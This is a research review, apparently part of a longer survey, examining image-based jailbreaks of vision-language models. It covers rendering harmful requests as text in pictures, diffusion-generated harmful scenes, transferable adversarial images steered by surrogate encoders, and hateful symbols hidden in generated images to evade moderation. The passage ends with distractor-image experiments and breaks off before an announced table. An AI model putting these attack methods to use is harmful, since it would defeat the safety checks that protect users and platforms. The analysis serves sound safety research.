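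The averages combine very different cases. CogVLM's success rate rose from 8% with typed questions to 87% with pictures, but the typed rate was low mostly because of confused replies, often that the image did not contain the information when no image had been sent. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52% for typed questions and 82% for pictures. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on an early language model with little refusal training answered 83% of the typed questions, which left little room for pictures to raise the rate. The clearest evidence comes from another version of MiniGPT-4, built on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained extensively to refuse harmful requests. On the seven topics where this version usually refused typed questions, pictures raised the success rate from 5% to 77%.

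In the same month, *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) moved only the key phrase of each request into the image and left the rest as typed text. The benchmark has 1,680 questions on 13 topics. LLaVA-1.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 41.0% of the questions when they were fully typed and to 71.5% when the key phrase appeared as written words in the image. A diffusion-generated picture of the phrase raised the rate only to 45.4%, and a picture with the words below it raised it to 72.1%. The benchmark includes political, legal, financial and health questions, most of which the model answered even when they were fully typed. On the other eight topics, which include fraud and physical harm, the average unsafe rate rose from 11% for typed questions to 55% for written words in the image.

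Liu and colleagues also warned that some of the twelve models they tested appeared safe only because they misread the picture or described it instead of answering. The researchers therefore counted explicit refusals separately from successful attacks, and found no model that combined a low attack success rate with a high refusal rate.

### Why refusal training might miss pictures

Both teams attributed the attacks' success to refusal training based on typed text. Connecting a vision encoder afterwards taught the model to interpret image tokens, but not to refuse harmful requests in images. Gong and colleagues wrote that the visual vectors were "only semantically but not safely aligned" with the text.

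They supported this by projecting each query's final vector onto a two-dimensional map. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, harmless and prohibited questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when rendered as images. However, a two-dimensional map can hide separation in other dimensions. CogVLM showed no separation for typed questions, so the map does not explain that model's behaviour.

FigStep rewords a request and moves it into an image, so Gong and colleagues tested the two changes separately in a control experiment on 50 questions. The results, shown in the table as success rates in percent, further complicate the explanation.

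| Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Plain question, in a picture | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| FigStep's wording, all typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| FigStep's wording, request in a picture | 92 | 90 | 82 |

Moving the plain question into a picture lowered the attack's success on two models, and the rise on MiniGPT-4 could be due to chance, since there were only 50 questions. Only the combination of new wording and a picture worked on all three models. If refusal training did not affect how the models handle image tokens, the plain question should have worked as a picture too, unless these early models had trouble answering questions they had to read from an image. We can't tell from the success rates whether a model refused or had that trouble.

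Wording may also explain some of the success of other picture-based attacks. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested harmful requests framed as comics and found that a text-only story sometimes worked as well as or better than the comic.

Newer models refuse plain rendered requests much more consistently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests. The models refused 79% to 99.6% of the requests when they were typed, and 62% to 100% when they were in the image and the typed text was neutral. The two rates were within about five points for seven models, including Gemma 4 31B, which refused rendered requests more often than typed ones (99.5% against 94.5%). The other three models refused rendered requests 12 to 18 points less often. The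 researchers had selected requests that models usually refuse when typed, so borderline requests might show a larger gap.

Models refused images that depicted something harmful without words less often, between 10% and 93% of the time with the same neutral text. Li and colleagues think reading the words in a picture activates the refusal mechanism the model learned from typed text. They looked for neurons that cause refusal by setting each candidate to its average value on harmless requests. They found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model using typed requests, and between zero and nine using harmful images. Setting the neurons found with typed requests to their harmless averages lowered refusal of typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusal of harmful images by 20. In some models, though, this mostly removed the standard refusal phrases and not the decision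 to refuse.

Attention measurements agree with this account but add little support. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the layers associated with refusal, harmful words received 16% of the attention on text tokens, while harmful image content received 3% of the attention on image tokens. An image usually has far more tokens than a short request, so spreading attention over more tokens would by itself lower the second figure.

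The 2023 explanation therefore still fits harmful pictures fairly well, but it no longer fits plain rendered words as well as it did. FigStep's results have become just as uneven. *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (2026) measured 0.3% for FigStep on GPT-5.4-mini and 89% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### A thousand attacks, typed and rendered

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) of Cisco tested four models on typed and rendered versions of 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests and attacks. They call the attack typographic prompt injection, but we class these prompts as rendered requests because no third party is involved.

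The researchers gave the model each prompt once as typed text and twelve times as an image, each time in a different font size from 6 to 28 pixels. The images showed black text on a white square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a short typed instruction told the model to follow the text in the picture. In another experiment, the researchers kept the text at 20 pixels and changed the image. Their ten transformations include the unchanged picture. The other nine are two rotations, two strengths of blur, added noise, lower contrast, inverted colours, a grey background, and a combination of blur, noise and low contrast.

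The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the typed version and the rendered ones. The average covers the ten sizes from 10 pixels up, and the gap is the best rendered rate minus the typed rate.

| Model | Typed | Best font size | Gap | Average, 10 to 28 px | 6 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 7.7 | −27.9 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 21.6 | −25.0 | 18.2 | 1.2 |
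| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0 | 75.5 | −9.5 | 74.1 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 48.2 | −0.7 | 44.8 | 23.9 |

Even at the most favourable size, rendering the prompts as images cut the success rate by almost four fifths on GPT-4o and by more than half on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate fell by about ten points on Mistral-Large-3 and barely changed on Qwen3-VL-4B. No model complied with these prompts more often as images than as text.

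Choosing the best of twelve sizes favours the pictures slightly, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. The unchanged 20-pixel picture appears in both experiments, which gives a rough check on that noise. Qwen3-VL scored 48.2% in one and 43.4% in the other, while the other three models' scores changed by less than two points. Qwen3-VL's gap of 0.7 points could therefore easily be five. The gaps on GPT-4o and Claude are far too large to result from this noise.

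The study has no condition that pairs a typed attack with an unrelated picture, so it can't separate the effect of moving the words into an image from the effect of adding any image. Adding an image can matter by itself, since Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image alone shifted refusal in 17 of 22 settings.

### The typed version was already an attack

FigStep compared its image prompts with plain typed questions. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead started from prompts that other researchers had designed to get harmful requests past refusal training as text. Their attack success rate for typed prompts therefore includes the effect of those designs, some of which may not work in an image.

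About 23% of the prompts came from GCG, a method that uses a model's gradients to compute a string of characters to add to a request. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% when rendered as images, which accounts for more than half of the model's total drop. Rendering may have weakened the strings, because GCG optimises them for an exact sequence of text tokens and a model given a picture receives image tokens instead. But losing the exact tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because the same prompts succeeded on Qwen3-VL 71.6% of the time when typed and 72.9% when rendered. Qwen3-VL might have answered many of these requests even without the added string.

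The paper describes Mistral's success rates on GCG prompts as similar for text and images, although they fell from 95.6% to 74.7%. On the ready-made jailbreak prompts, which make up 58% of the set, the rate fell from 10.1% to 2.2% for GPT-4o and from 42.8% to 21.0% for Claude. Rendering prompts as images therefore also reduced success on prompts without computed strings.

The choice of baseline also helps explain why FigStep found the opposite effect on the same model. Gong and colleagues reported success rates on GPT-4o of 28% for plain typed questions and 48% for FigStep's pictures. A picture combined with wording designed for it can do better than a plain question, even if a picture of an attack designed for typed text does worse than the typed original. Both results can be true, but neither measures the effect of the image alone.

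### The distance between a picture and its text

Balakrishnan and colleagues also wanted to predict which renderings would work. They used embedding models, which, like CLIP, place pictures and text in one vector space. One was JinaCLIP and the other was Qwen3-VL-Embedding. For a prompt with text vector t and a picture of it with image vector v, the text-image embedding distance is

d = ‖ v/‖v‖ − t/‖t‖ ‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(v, t)).

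Larger text gives the picture a vector more like that of the typed prompt. With JinaCLIP, the average distance between the two vectors fell from 1.265 for 6-pixel text to 1.090 for 28-pixel text, so cosine similarity rose from about 0.20 to 0.41. The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and about 1.41 when they are at right angles.

Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation r between average distance and success rate ranged from −0.71 to −0.93 for the four models and two embedding models. The researchers conclude that distance is a robust predictor of attack success and suggest that it could help spot risky images with little computation.

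That conclusion rests on twelve points per model and depends mostly on two of them, the results at 6 and 8 pixels. Success rises steeply from 6 to 10 pixels and then stays nearly flat, while distance keeps falling. The next table shows how the correlations, calculated from the published averages, change without those two points. The last column replaces distance with a yes-or-no variable for whether the text is at least 10 pixels high.

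| Model | JinaCLIP, all sizes | JinaCLIP, 10 px and up | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, all sizes | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 10 px and up | At least 10 px? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | +0.21 | −0.84 | +0.08 | +0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.73 | +0.80 | −0.81 | +0.46 | +0.90 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −0.71 | −0.13 | −0.90 | −0.45 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.80 | −0.57 | −0.93 | −0.59 | +0.77 |

With ten points, a correlation needs an absolute value above about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the recalculated value for Claude meets that threshold, and it has the wrong sign, because the renderings closest to the typed text succeeded least. The yes-or-no variable predicts success better than the JinaCLIP distance on three of the four models. Its cutoff was chosen from the same data, which makes it look better than it should, but the comparison still shows that little of the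 pattern requires an embedding model to explain. Across font sizes, distance may mostly reflect whether the model can read the text.

Studies find that legibility has similar effects on harmless tasks. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports that models answered knowledge questions 15 points less accurately on average when the questions were shown as images, but that large, clean lettering almost closed the gap in the one model tested for this. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), the choice of font changed accuracy by up to 38 points, and most models became much less accurate below half the original resolution.

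Distance also fails to predict which attacks work. Prompts from the GPTFuzz method had the smallest average distance from their images, 1.07, but never succeeded on GPT-4o at 20 pixels. Prompts from the TAP method had a larger average distance, 1.12, and succeeded 38.4% of the time. This makes sense if distance measures how well an image conveys its text, whatever the request. A filter based on distance would then presumably flag a clear image of a recipe too. Anyone screening images would also need the original text, or a list of known attacks, to calculate the distance.

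### Rotation, blur and errors in the summary

The image transformations are a somewhat better test, because they all start from readable text. Distance and success were again correlated, with r between −0.63 and −0.99. The paper's conclusion describes all these correlations as significant at the 1% level, but the reported p-values are 0.052 for GPT-4o with Qwen3-VL-Embedding and 0.020 for Qwen3-VL with JinaCLIP.

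Changes to colour, contrast and noise had little effect. Heavy blur reduced attack success from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral. The distance between picture and text, as measured by JinaCLIP, did not always predict success. Moderately blurred pictures were further from the text than pictures rotated by 30 degrees, but attacks succeeded more often with the blurred pictures (14.9% on Claude and 73.5% on Mistral) than with the rotated ones (8.3% and 37.7%).

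The paper says that rotation affects GPT-4o and Claude less than the other two models. This is true of GPT-4o, whose rate went from 6.0% to 6.1% at 30 degrees. But Claude's rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3%, a relative drop of 54% and the largest of the four. The drop looks small only in percentage points, because Claude started from a low rate. The researchers' blog post, by Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues, correctly says that a 30-degree rotation roughly halved the rate for Claude, Mistral and Qwen3-VL. The paper's abstract also describes the rates at 6 pixels as near zero, which fits GPT-4o and Claude but not Mistral at 15% or Qwen3-VL at 24%.

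### Failing to read and refusing

A rendered attack can fail because the model can't read the text or because it reads the text and refuses. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) counted these failures separately for 50 prompts under each of several kinds of degradation. When the text was 6 pixels high, GPT-4o responded that it could not read 35 of the 50 images and refused only 10. When the text was larger but rotated by 90 degrees, it responded that it could not read 12 and refused 28. The success rate was zero in both conditions, although the main cause of failure differed.

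The researchers then altered the pictures to try to bring them closer to their text in the embedding space. On GPT-4o, unreadable cases at 6 pixels fell from 35 to 10, but refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one attack succeeded. GPT-4o had refused fewer requests before the changes because it could not read as much of the text. By contrast, Claude's empty answers to heavily blurred pictures fell from 39 to 14, and it complied with 14 requests after the changes.

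These counts show that both kinds of failure occur, but not how common each is in general. According to Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* blog series, the team chose prompts that worked on both GPT-4o and Claude when typed but failed on both as degraded images, so both models started at 0% attack success. Some of those failures would probably have become successes on a second try with the same image, but the researchers report no such rerun. On Mistral and Qwen3-VL, which were not used to select the prompts, the changes raised success in some settings and lowered it in others.

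### Text that is only partly legible

Legibility might also affect refusal. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 770 harmful prompts rendered as images at nine resolutions. Compliance was much higher at intermediate resolutions than at either extreme. The models hardly ever complied at the lowest resolutions, where they could not read the text, and complied about as often as with typed text at the highest, where they read it well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rate rose from 0% on typed prompts to 42.9% at its most vulnerable resolution, where it could still transcribe 92% of the characters. GPT-4.1's rose from 12.7% to 32.5%.

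Balakrishnan and colleagues found the reverse for Claude, with success rates of 46.6% for typed prompts and at most 21.6% for pictures. The difference in prompts probably matters most. Song and colleagues put every request into the same role-play wording, and none of the typed requests succeeded on Claude, which suggests that it had learned to recognise that kind of prompt. A partly legible picture may have kept the request readable while obscuring the familiar pattern. The role-play wording also accounts for much of the effect's size. Without it, the success rates for the largest Qwen3-VL model were 0% for typed requests, 3.1% for clear pictures and 11.7% for degraded ones. With it, they were 31.4%, 35.1% and 67.4%.

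The Cisco data show the same pattern weakly, if at all. The attack success rate against Claude peaked at 10 pixels, the smallest text size the model read reliably, and averaged 17.8% at larger sizes. The other three models show no clear peak at 10 pixels.

Song and colleagues propose that deciphering degraded text uses up capacity that the model would otherwise use to check for harm. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's vectors to distinguish harmful from harmless typed text, then applied it to pictures of text. It detected harmful text in early layers when the pictures were clear, but only in later layers when they were degraded. Attack success stayed high when the researchers padded the degraded pictures to take up as many tokens as the clear ones, so a shortage of image tokens is not the cause. These results support the idea that the model recognises harmful content later when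 text is degraded, but they do not show that reading and safety checks compete for capacity, since late recognition alone could produce the same failures.

### Missing filters and a generous judge

Balakrishnan and colleagues accessed GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral through Microsoft's Azure service with the provider's guardrails turned off, and ran Qwen3-VL themselves, so their results reflect the models' own refusals. A finished product may also filter typed messages and perhaps text extracted from images. If a filter catches typed attacks more often than attacks rendered as images, rendering could make an attack more likely to succeed against the product, even though it lowers the success rate against the model alone. Gong and colleagues attributed FigStep's lower success on GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, partly to a tool that read the text in images.

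GPT-4o judged the answers, including its own. Its instructions set a generous standard by counting any information that might assist the harmful request as a success, even if the answer came with warnings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three judging procedures to the same eight attacks on three models, and the average success rate was 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8% depending on the procedure. The ranking of the attacks also changed. In FigStep's smaller test, an automated judge found 72% success on LLaVA, while people had found 92%.

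Using the same judge for typed and rendered prompts removes part of this problem, because a judge that is equally lenient with both leaves the direction of a large gap unchanged. But the judge may be more lenient with rendered prompts. Models sometimes describe or transcribe an image they receive, and a judge that checks for any relevant information could count that as help. This error would raise the rates for rendered prompts, so it could not have caused the large drops on GPT-4o and Claude, but it could have made the gaps on Mistral and Qwen3-VL look smaller than they are.

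## Experiments with images made by diffusion models

Researches use diffusion models to attack vision-language models in two ways. Some steer the generator towards a natural-looking picture that a vision encoder represents as something else, so that the model describes, for example, a bird on a branch as a skateboarder. Others have the generator draw an ordinary scene whose subject suggests a harmful topic, and send it with a harmful request. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, catalogued ten papers on vision-language models and found only two that steered the generator. In most of the others, the generator only supplied pictures, so photographs might have worked just as well.

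### Guidance as an equation

For a noisy picture xₜ, a diffusion model's predicted noise, ε̂(xₜ, t), also gives an estimate of the score, which is the direction in which a small change makes the picture more probable according to the image model:

∇ log p(xₜ) ≈ −ε̂(xₜ, t) / √(1 − aₜ),

where 1 − aₜ is the variance of the noise at step t. To draw a chosen target, the program needs the score given that target. Bayes' rule splits it into two parts:

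∇ log p(xₜ | target) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(target | xₜ).

The first part keeps the picture realistic and the second pulls it towards the target. An attacker can't calculate the second part for a closed model, but can estimate it with surrogate encoders. Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, did this with several CLIP encoders. Their method, AdvDiffVLM, uses

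guided score = −ε̂(xₜ, t) / √(1 − aₜ) + s · ∇ Σᵢ wᵢ cos(φᵢ(xₜ), φᵢ(y)),

where y is a picture of the target, φᵢ(y) is the vector that encoder i computes for it, and s sets the strength of the pull. The weights wᵢ change from step to step so that the picture approaches the target at a similar pace in every encoder. The paper prints the second term with a minus sign, which would push the picture away from the target. Since the attack works, the code presumably adds the term, as standard guidance does.

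The process starts from a noisy version of a photograph, so the result still resembles the original. A mask spreads the changes across the picture and keeps most of them away from the main subject.

### Why pixel noise washes out

Most earlier attacks have the same goal but change pixels directly. They search for a change δ that brings the vectors of x + δ close to the target's while keeping the change to each pixel, |δⱼ|, below a fixed limit. The limit keeps the changes small but doesn't make them look natural, so the image often looks grainy.

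A denoiser tends to remove such grain because photographs seldom contain it. Suppose that, along some direction, clean pictures and the noise are both normally distributed around zero, with variances v and n. The best estimate of the clean value is then the observed value times v/(v + n). With n = 0.1, a direction with v = 9, such as a broad change of brightness, keeps 99% of its value, while a fine pattern with v = 0.01 keeps only 9%. In guided diffusion, the gradient pushes the image again at every step while the image model counteracts implausible changes, so the changes that accumulate are mostly plausible under the image model.

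Guo and colleagues use this argument to explain why AdvDiffVLM did better than AdvDiffuser, an earlier method for attacking image classifiers. AdvDiffuser adds adversarial noise to the half-finished picture at each step, and later steps remove much of it. But the difference is partly one of degree, because each denoising step is linear in the score, so a gradient added to the score is also added to the picture. AdvDiffuser runs an inner loop of pixel changes at every step, while AdvDiffVLM adds a single clipped gradient. AdvDiffuser also restricts its changes to a smaller area, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of denoising.

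A test with DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a finished picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, gives more direct evidence. On four open models, the strongest pixel-noise attack lost 95% to 96% of its successes after DiffPure, and AdvDiffVLM lost 76% to 85%. AdvDiffuser lost 67% to 88%, about the same as AdvDiffVLM, though its success rate was much lower to begin with. Changes that have already been through one denoiser may simply be more likely to survive another, however they were added.

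### AdvDiffVLM against its rivals

Guo and colleagues tried to make models describe photographs as scenes from 1,000 unrelated captions. They counted an attempt as successful if the description included the main object in the target caption. The table gives success rates in percent and the time needed to make one image. The AdvDiffuser results are for its better version, which Guo and colleagues had adapted to this task.

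| Method | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Img2LLM | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest pixel noise | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Strongest pixel noise | 51.8 | 47.8 | 89.5 | 40.6 | 732 |
| AdvDiffuser | 10.4 | 9.6 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 602 |
| AdvDiffVLM | 66.7 | 58.6 | 91.2 | 43.8 | 139 |

AdvDiffVLM had the highest success rate on all four models, but its lead over the strongest pixel-noise attack was under four percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 and Img2LLM. In the paper's timings, it was about 4 to 9 times faster than AdvDiffuser and the stronger pixel-noise attacks, slightly below the advertised speed-up of 5 to 10 times. It was slower than three simple pixel-noise attacks that rarely worked.

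The advantage also depends on using several surrogate encoders. With only one, one of the pixel-noise attacks brought descriptions from three of the four models in that test slightly closer to the target.

The differences on commercial systems were smaller still. On 100 pictures, AdvDiffVLM succeeded 37% of the time against GPT-4V, 17% against Google's Gemini, 26% against Microsoft's Copilot and 58% against Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The strongest pixel-noise attack succeeded 35%, 12%, 25% and 50% of the time. Each rate has a standard error of three to five points, so chance could account for any of the gaps. The experiment shows that pictures made with open encoders could mislead closed systems of that period, but pixel noise worked nearly as well.

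Image quality improved slightly. On SSIM, which measures similarity to the original and gives identical images a score of 1, AdvDiffVLM scored 0.70, the strongest pixel noise 0.69 and AdvDiffuser 0.65. AdvDiffuser did best on BRISQUE, which rates a picture without looking at the original and gives better pictures lower scores. It scored 15, against 33 for AdvDiffVLM and 56 for the pixel noise. Neither measure tests whether a person would notice something wrong.

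The other steered attack in Alotaibi and Ahmed's catalogue dates from 2024. It disturbs the attention layers inside the generator and was tested on CLIP and similar models, not on chatbots. The guided-diffusion methods they list from 2025 all target image classifiers. One of them, by Huang and Tang, needs no extra training and reportedly still works after DiffPure. Another, by Collins and colleagues, aims for the border between the right class and a wrong one, where images resemble naturally occurring mistakes. The catalogue leaves out several borderline works. AdvDiffVLM is the only steered attack in it with results on commercial vision-language models, and those systems are now more than two years old.

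### Harmful scenes beside harmful requests

*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called HADES, in which a diffusion model draws a scene to accompany a harmful request. Before building HADES, the researchers tested how much adding any picture would change the answers. They wrote 750 harmful requests about violence, financial crime, privacy, self-harm and cruelty to animals, and sent each one without an image, with a blank image, and with a photograph from the web that matched its key phrase. The table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier trained on human judgements labelled harmful.

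| Model | No image | Blank image | Web photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4V | 4.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

On LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and Gemini, adding a blank image raised the rate of harmful answers at least two thirds as much as adding a relevant photograph did. Gemini's rate without an image was exactly zero, which is odd because the text-only Gemini Pro gave harmful answers to 7.5% of the same requests. The zero may reflect how the service handled messages without an image, in which case the effect of adding an image is smaller than the table shows.

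The photographs raised every model's rate 3 to 15 points above the blank-image level. These were existing pictures, so a relevant image can have an effect even if a diffusion model didn't make it.

Li and colleagues suspected that training a language model to use images weakens the effect of its refusal training. MiniGPT-4, whose language model stayed fixed during the image training, was harder to attack than MiniGPT-v2, which builds on the same language model but adjusts it. The two differ in other ways too, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

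HADES combines three parts. It moves the harmful key phrase from the typed request into the image as written words. It adds a scene generated from a description that a language model rewrites over several rounds to make the picture more harmful. On open models, it also adds a panel of pixels calculated from the model's gradients. The researchers added the parts one at a time and measured the attack success rate, in percent.

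| Model | Phrase typed and in image | Phrase only in image | Generated scene added | Calculated panel added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 65.6 | 58.1 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, lightly tuned | 62.1 | 48.0 | 78.9 | 88.9 |
| LLaVA on Llama 2 Chat | 31.1 | 37.6 | 64.9 | 82.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 34.4 | 51.3 | 71.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4V | 1.7 | 3.2 | 15.1 | not tested |

The generated scene added between 12 and 31 points, more than either of the other parts on every model. Removing the phrase from the typed request helped on three models but hurt on both versions of LLaVA-1.5, a result Li and colleagues attribute partly to poor reading. The scene may therefore have both made refusal less likely and helped a model that misread the words work out what the request was about.

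Neither explanation requires a diffusion model. The researchers chose one because they thought real photographs could only be so harmful, but they did not test photographs in place of the generated scene. Their best evidence for using a generator is that the success rate rose on every model as the language model did more rounds of rewriting. This shows that the picture's content matters and that a generator makes that content easy to adjust. A suitable photograph, where one exists, might work as well.

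Adding a generated picture to the written words does not always make an attack more effective. In MM-SafetyBench, it barely changed LLaVA-1.5's rate of unsafe answers. That benchmark used different questions and did not rewrite the picture's description to make it more harmful, but it is unclear which of these differences explains the gap in results.

Later attacks use the generator in much the same way. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the 2025 attack IDEATOR, in which a vision-language model generates ideas for images and a diffusion model draws them. The attack reportedly succeeded 94% of the time on MiniGPT-4, 46% on GPT-4o and 20% on Claude 3.5. *VERA-V* (Liao, Lochab and Zhang, 2026) combines a generated picture with written words and distractors.

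### Words and shapes hidden in scenes

A generated scene can also contain a word or symbol that people see more easily when they squint or step back. The user gives the generator a description and a black-and-white layout, and an add-on called ControlNet makes the scene's light and dark areas follow the layout. People have used this method to spread hateful symbols in pictures that look harmless. The aim is usually to get past a moderation model, so the attack succeeds when the model fails to detect the hidden word or symbol.

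Models miss many hidden characters that people can see. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and ten people on reading digits, letters and Chinese characters hidden in pictures. Some pictures were generated scenes, and others were plain textures, such as stripes and random noise, made without AI. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Reader | Plain characters | Hidden in a texture | Hidden in a generated scene |
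|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 25.8 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235B | 97.7 | 20.0 | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| People | not tested | 99.5 | 99.0 |

The failure does not depend on diffusion, since it also occurs with the textures. Character size mattered more in those pictures, where Gemini read 74% of the small characters and only 2% of the large ones. These results agree with İncidelen and colleagues' finding, also made without generated images, that models read sharp outlines but miss soft shading in the same place.

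The people in this test knew they were looking for characters, and they could squint or move back. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about what people notice at first sight. The researchers generated 1,860 scenes from 62 hateful words and symbols, and three members of the team examined each one. They saw the message immediately in 1,031 scenes and only after blurring or shrinking the image in another 540. In the remaining 289, the message was incomplete or unrecognisable. These three annotators knew the list of messages, so ordinary viewers would probably notice fewer.

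Qu and colleagues then asked nine vision-language models whether the 1,571 pictures with a recognisable message were hateful. GPT-4o flagged every message when it appeared openly, but only about 3% of the hidden ones. It flagged only 4% to 5% even of the pictures where annotators saw the message at once. Models declining to mention slurs they saw can't be the main reason for these low rates, because no model identified more than 10% of hidden digits either.

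*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested eleven models on pictures containing hidden words or objects. Even when given the hidden word or a description of the hidden object, most models denied seeing it, and none recognised more than 11% of the words or of the objects. When the researchers shrank the pictures, the same models recognised 91% to 100%. The test had only 112 pictures, and the researchers had chosen a setting at which people could see the hidden content.

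### Where the hidden shape gets lost

Tu and colleagues attribute the failure to fine detail in the background, which draws attention away from the larger shapes. They used a CLIP encoder to find the areas of each picture that received the most attention. When the characters were plain, nearly all of these areas lay on them, but when the characters were hidden, only 60% did. Filtering out fine detail while leaving the coarse shapes unchanged raised this to 74%, and then shrinking the picture raised it to 88%.

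The filtering is a proper intervention, so it supports the claim that background detail shifts attention. But 60% is more than half, and accuracy on generated scenes was about 4%. The encoder may attend to the right places but represent the leaves and windows there instead of the letter they form.

Qu and colleagues found signs of this in CLIP. Its vectors grouped the pictures by scene, regardless of the message, and were closer to descriptions of the scene than to the hidden words. But the vectors still contain some information about the message. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, trained a detector on vectors from a fixed CLIP encoder and tested it on messages it had not seen in training. Using only the original picture, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless pictures) was 79.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding six altered versions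 of each picture raised this to 93.2%. The harmless pictures all contained digits, so the detector may partly have learned to tell digits from other shapes.

Shrinking the picture helps much less when the hidden content is faint. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 6,000 pictures with shapes and four-letter strings hidden at three strengths. The table gives the percentage that Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified from the original picture, from a shrunken copy, and from a layout that a small trained network had reconstructed.

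| Hidden content | Original picture | Shrunken copy | Reconstructed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, faintest | 1.1 | 2.8 | 45.4 |
| Shapes, clearest | 12.3 | 37.4 | 69.6 |
| Strings, faintest | 0.1 | 9.1 | 28.3 |
| Strings, clearest | 6.9 | 82.9 | 81.5 |

Liu and colleagues also replaced real words with anagrams. Accuracy fell by 35 points with shrinking and by 32 with the reconstructed layout, so the model had probably guessed some of the real words from partial evidence.

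How well reconstruction works depends on which tool hid the content, whereas how well shrinking works should not. The reconstruction network was trained on images made with one version of ControlNet. On images made with a different version, its accuracy on shapes fell to 5%, below the 23% that Tu and colleagues achieved by combining filtering and shrinking.

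## Experiments on irrelevant images and wrong answers

A vision-language model can also answer wrongly because of image content that nobody meant as an attack. For example, a user may attach six photographs and ask about one of them, or photograph a worksheet with a second diagram in the margin. To study this, researchers start with a question that a model can answer, add distractors that leave the right answer unchanged, and measure how accuracy and attention change.

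### Up to five irrelevant pictures

Huynh and colleagues took 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five existing benchmarks. Each question needs only one picture. The CLEVR questions are about the sizes of objects in computer-drawn scenes, the What'sUp questions are about where one object is relative to another, and the MIMIC questions are about counting. CV-Bench and BLINK include several such tasks. They asked each question with the relevant picture alone, then with one, two, three and five distractors in random order. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision.

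A distractor that contained the objects in the question would give the model a reason to answer differently. The researchers ruled this out for CLEVR by using exact descriptions of the scenes. For CV-Bench, BLINK and What'sUp, they mostly relied on a vision-language model to reject pictures that could support an answer. MIMIC came with its own distractors. Many CV-Bench questions refer to an object in a coloured box, so the researchers drew similar boxes on the distractors to prevent a model from finding the relevant picture by looking for boxes.

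They also repeated every question with the options in different orders, so that the right answer appeared once in each position. Let cᵢᵣ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in order r, and 0 otherwise. With N questions and Kᵢ options for question i, the two scores are

mean accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Kᵢ) Σᵣ cᵢᵣ,

circular accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ Πᵣ cᵢᵣ.

Circular accuracy gives credit for a question only if the model answers correctly in every order of the answer options tested. With four options, independent random guesses would score about 0.4% on this measure, compared with 25% on ordinary accuracy.

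Mean accuracy across the three models and five benchmarks fell by 3.7 percentage points with one distractor and by 13.3 with five. When the researchers replaced the distractors with solid black images of the same size, which add the same number of image tokens, accuracy fell by only 0.9 and 3.2 points. About three quarters of the loss with five distractors therefore came from the content of the images rather than the longer input.

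The table gives Qwen2.5-VL's mean accuracy, in percent. In the last column, the prompt said which picture was relevant.

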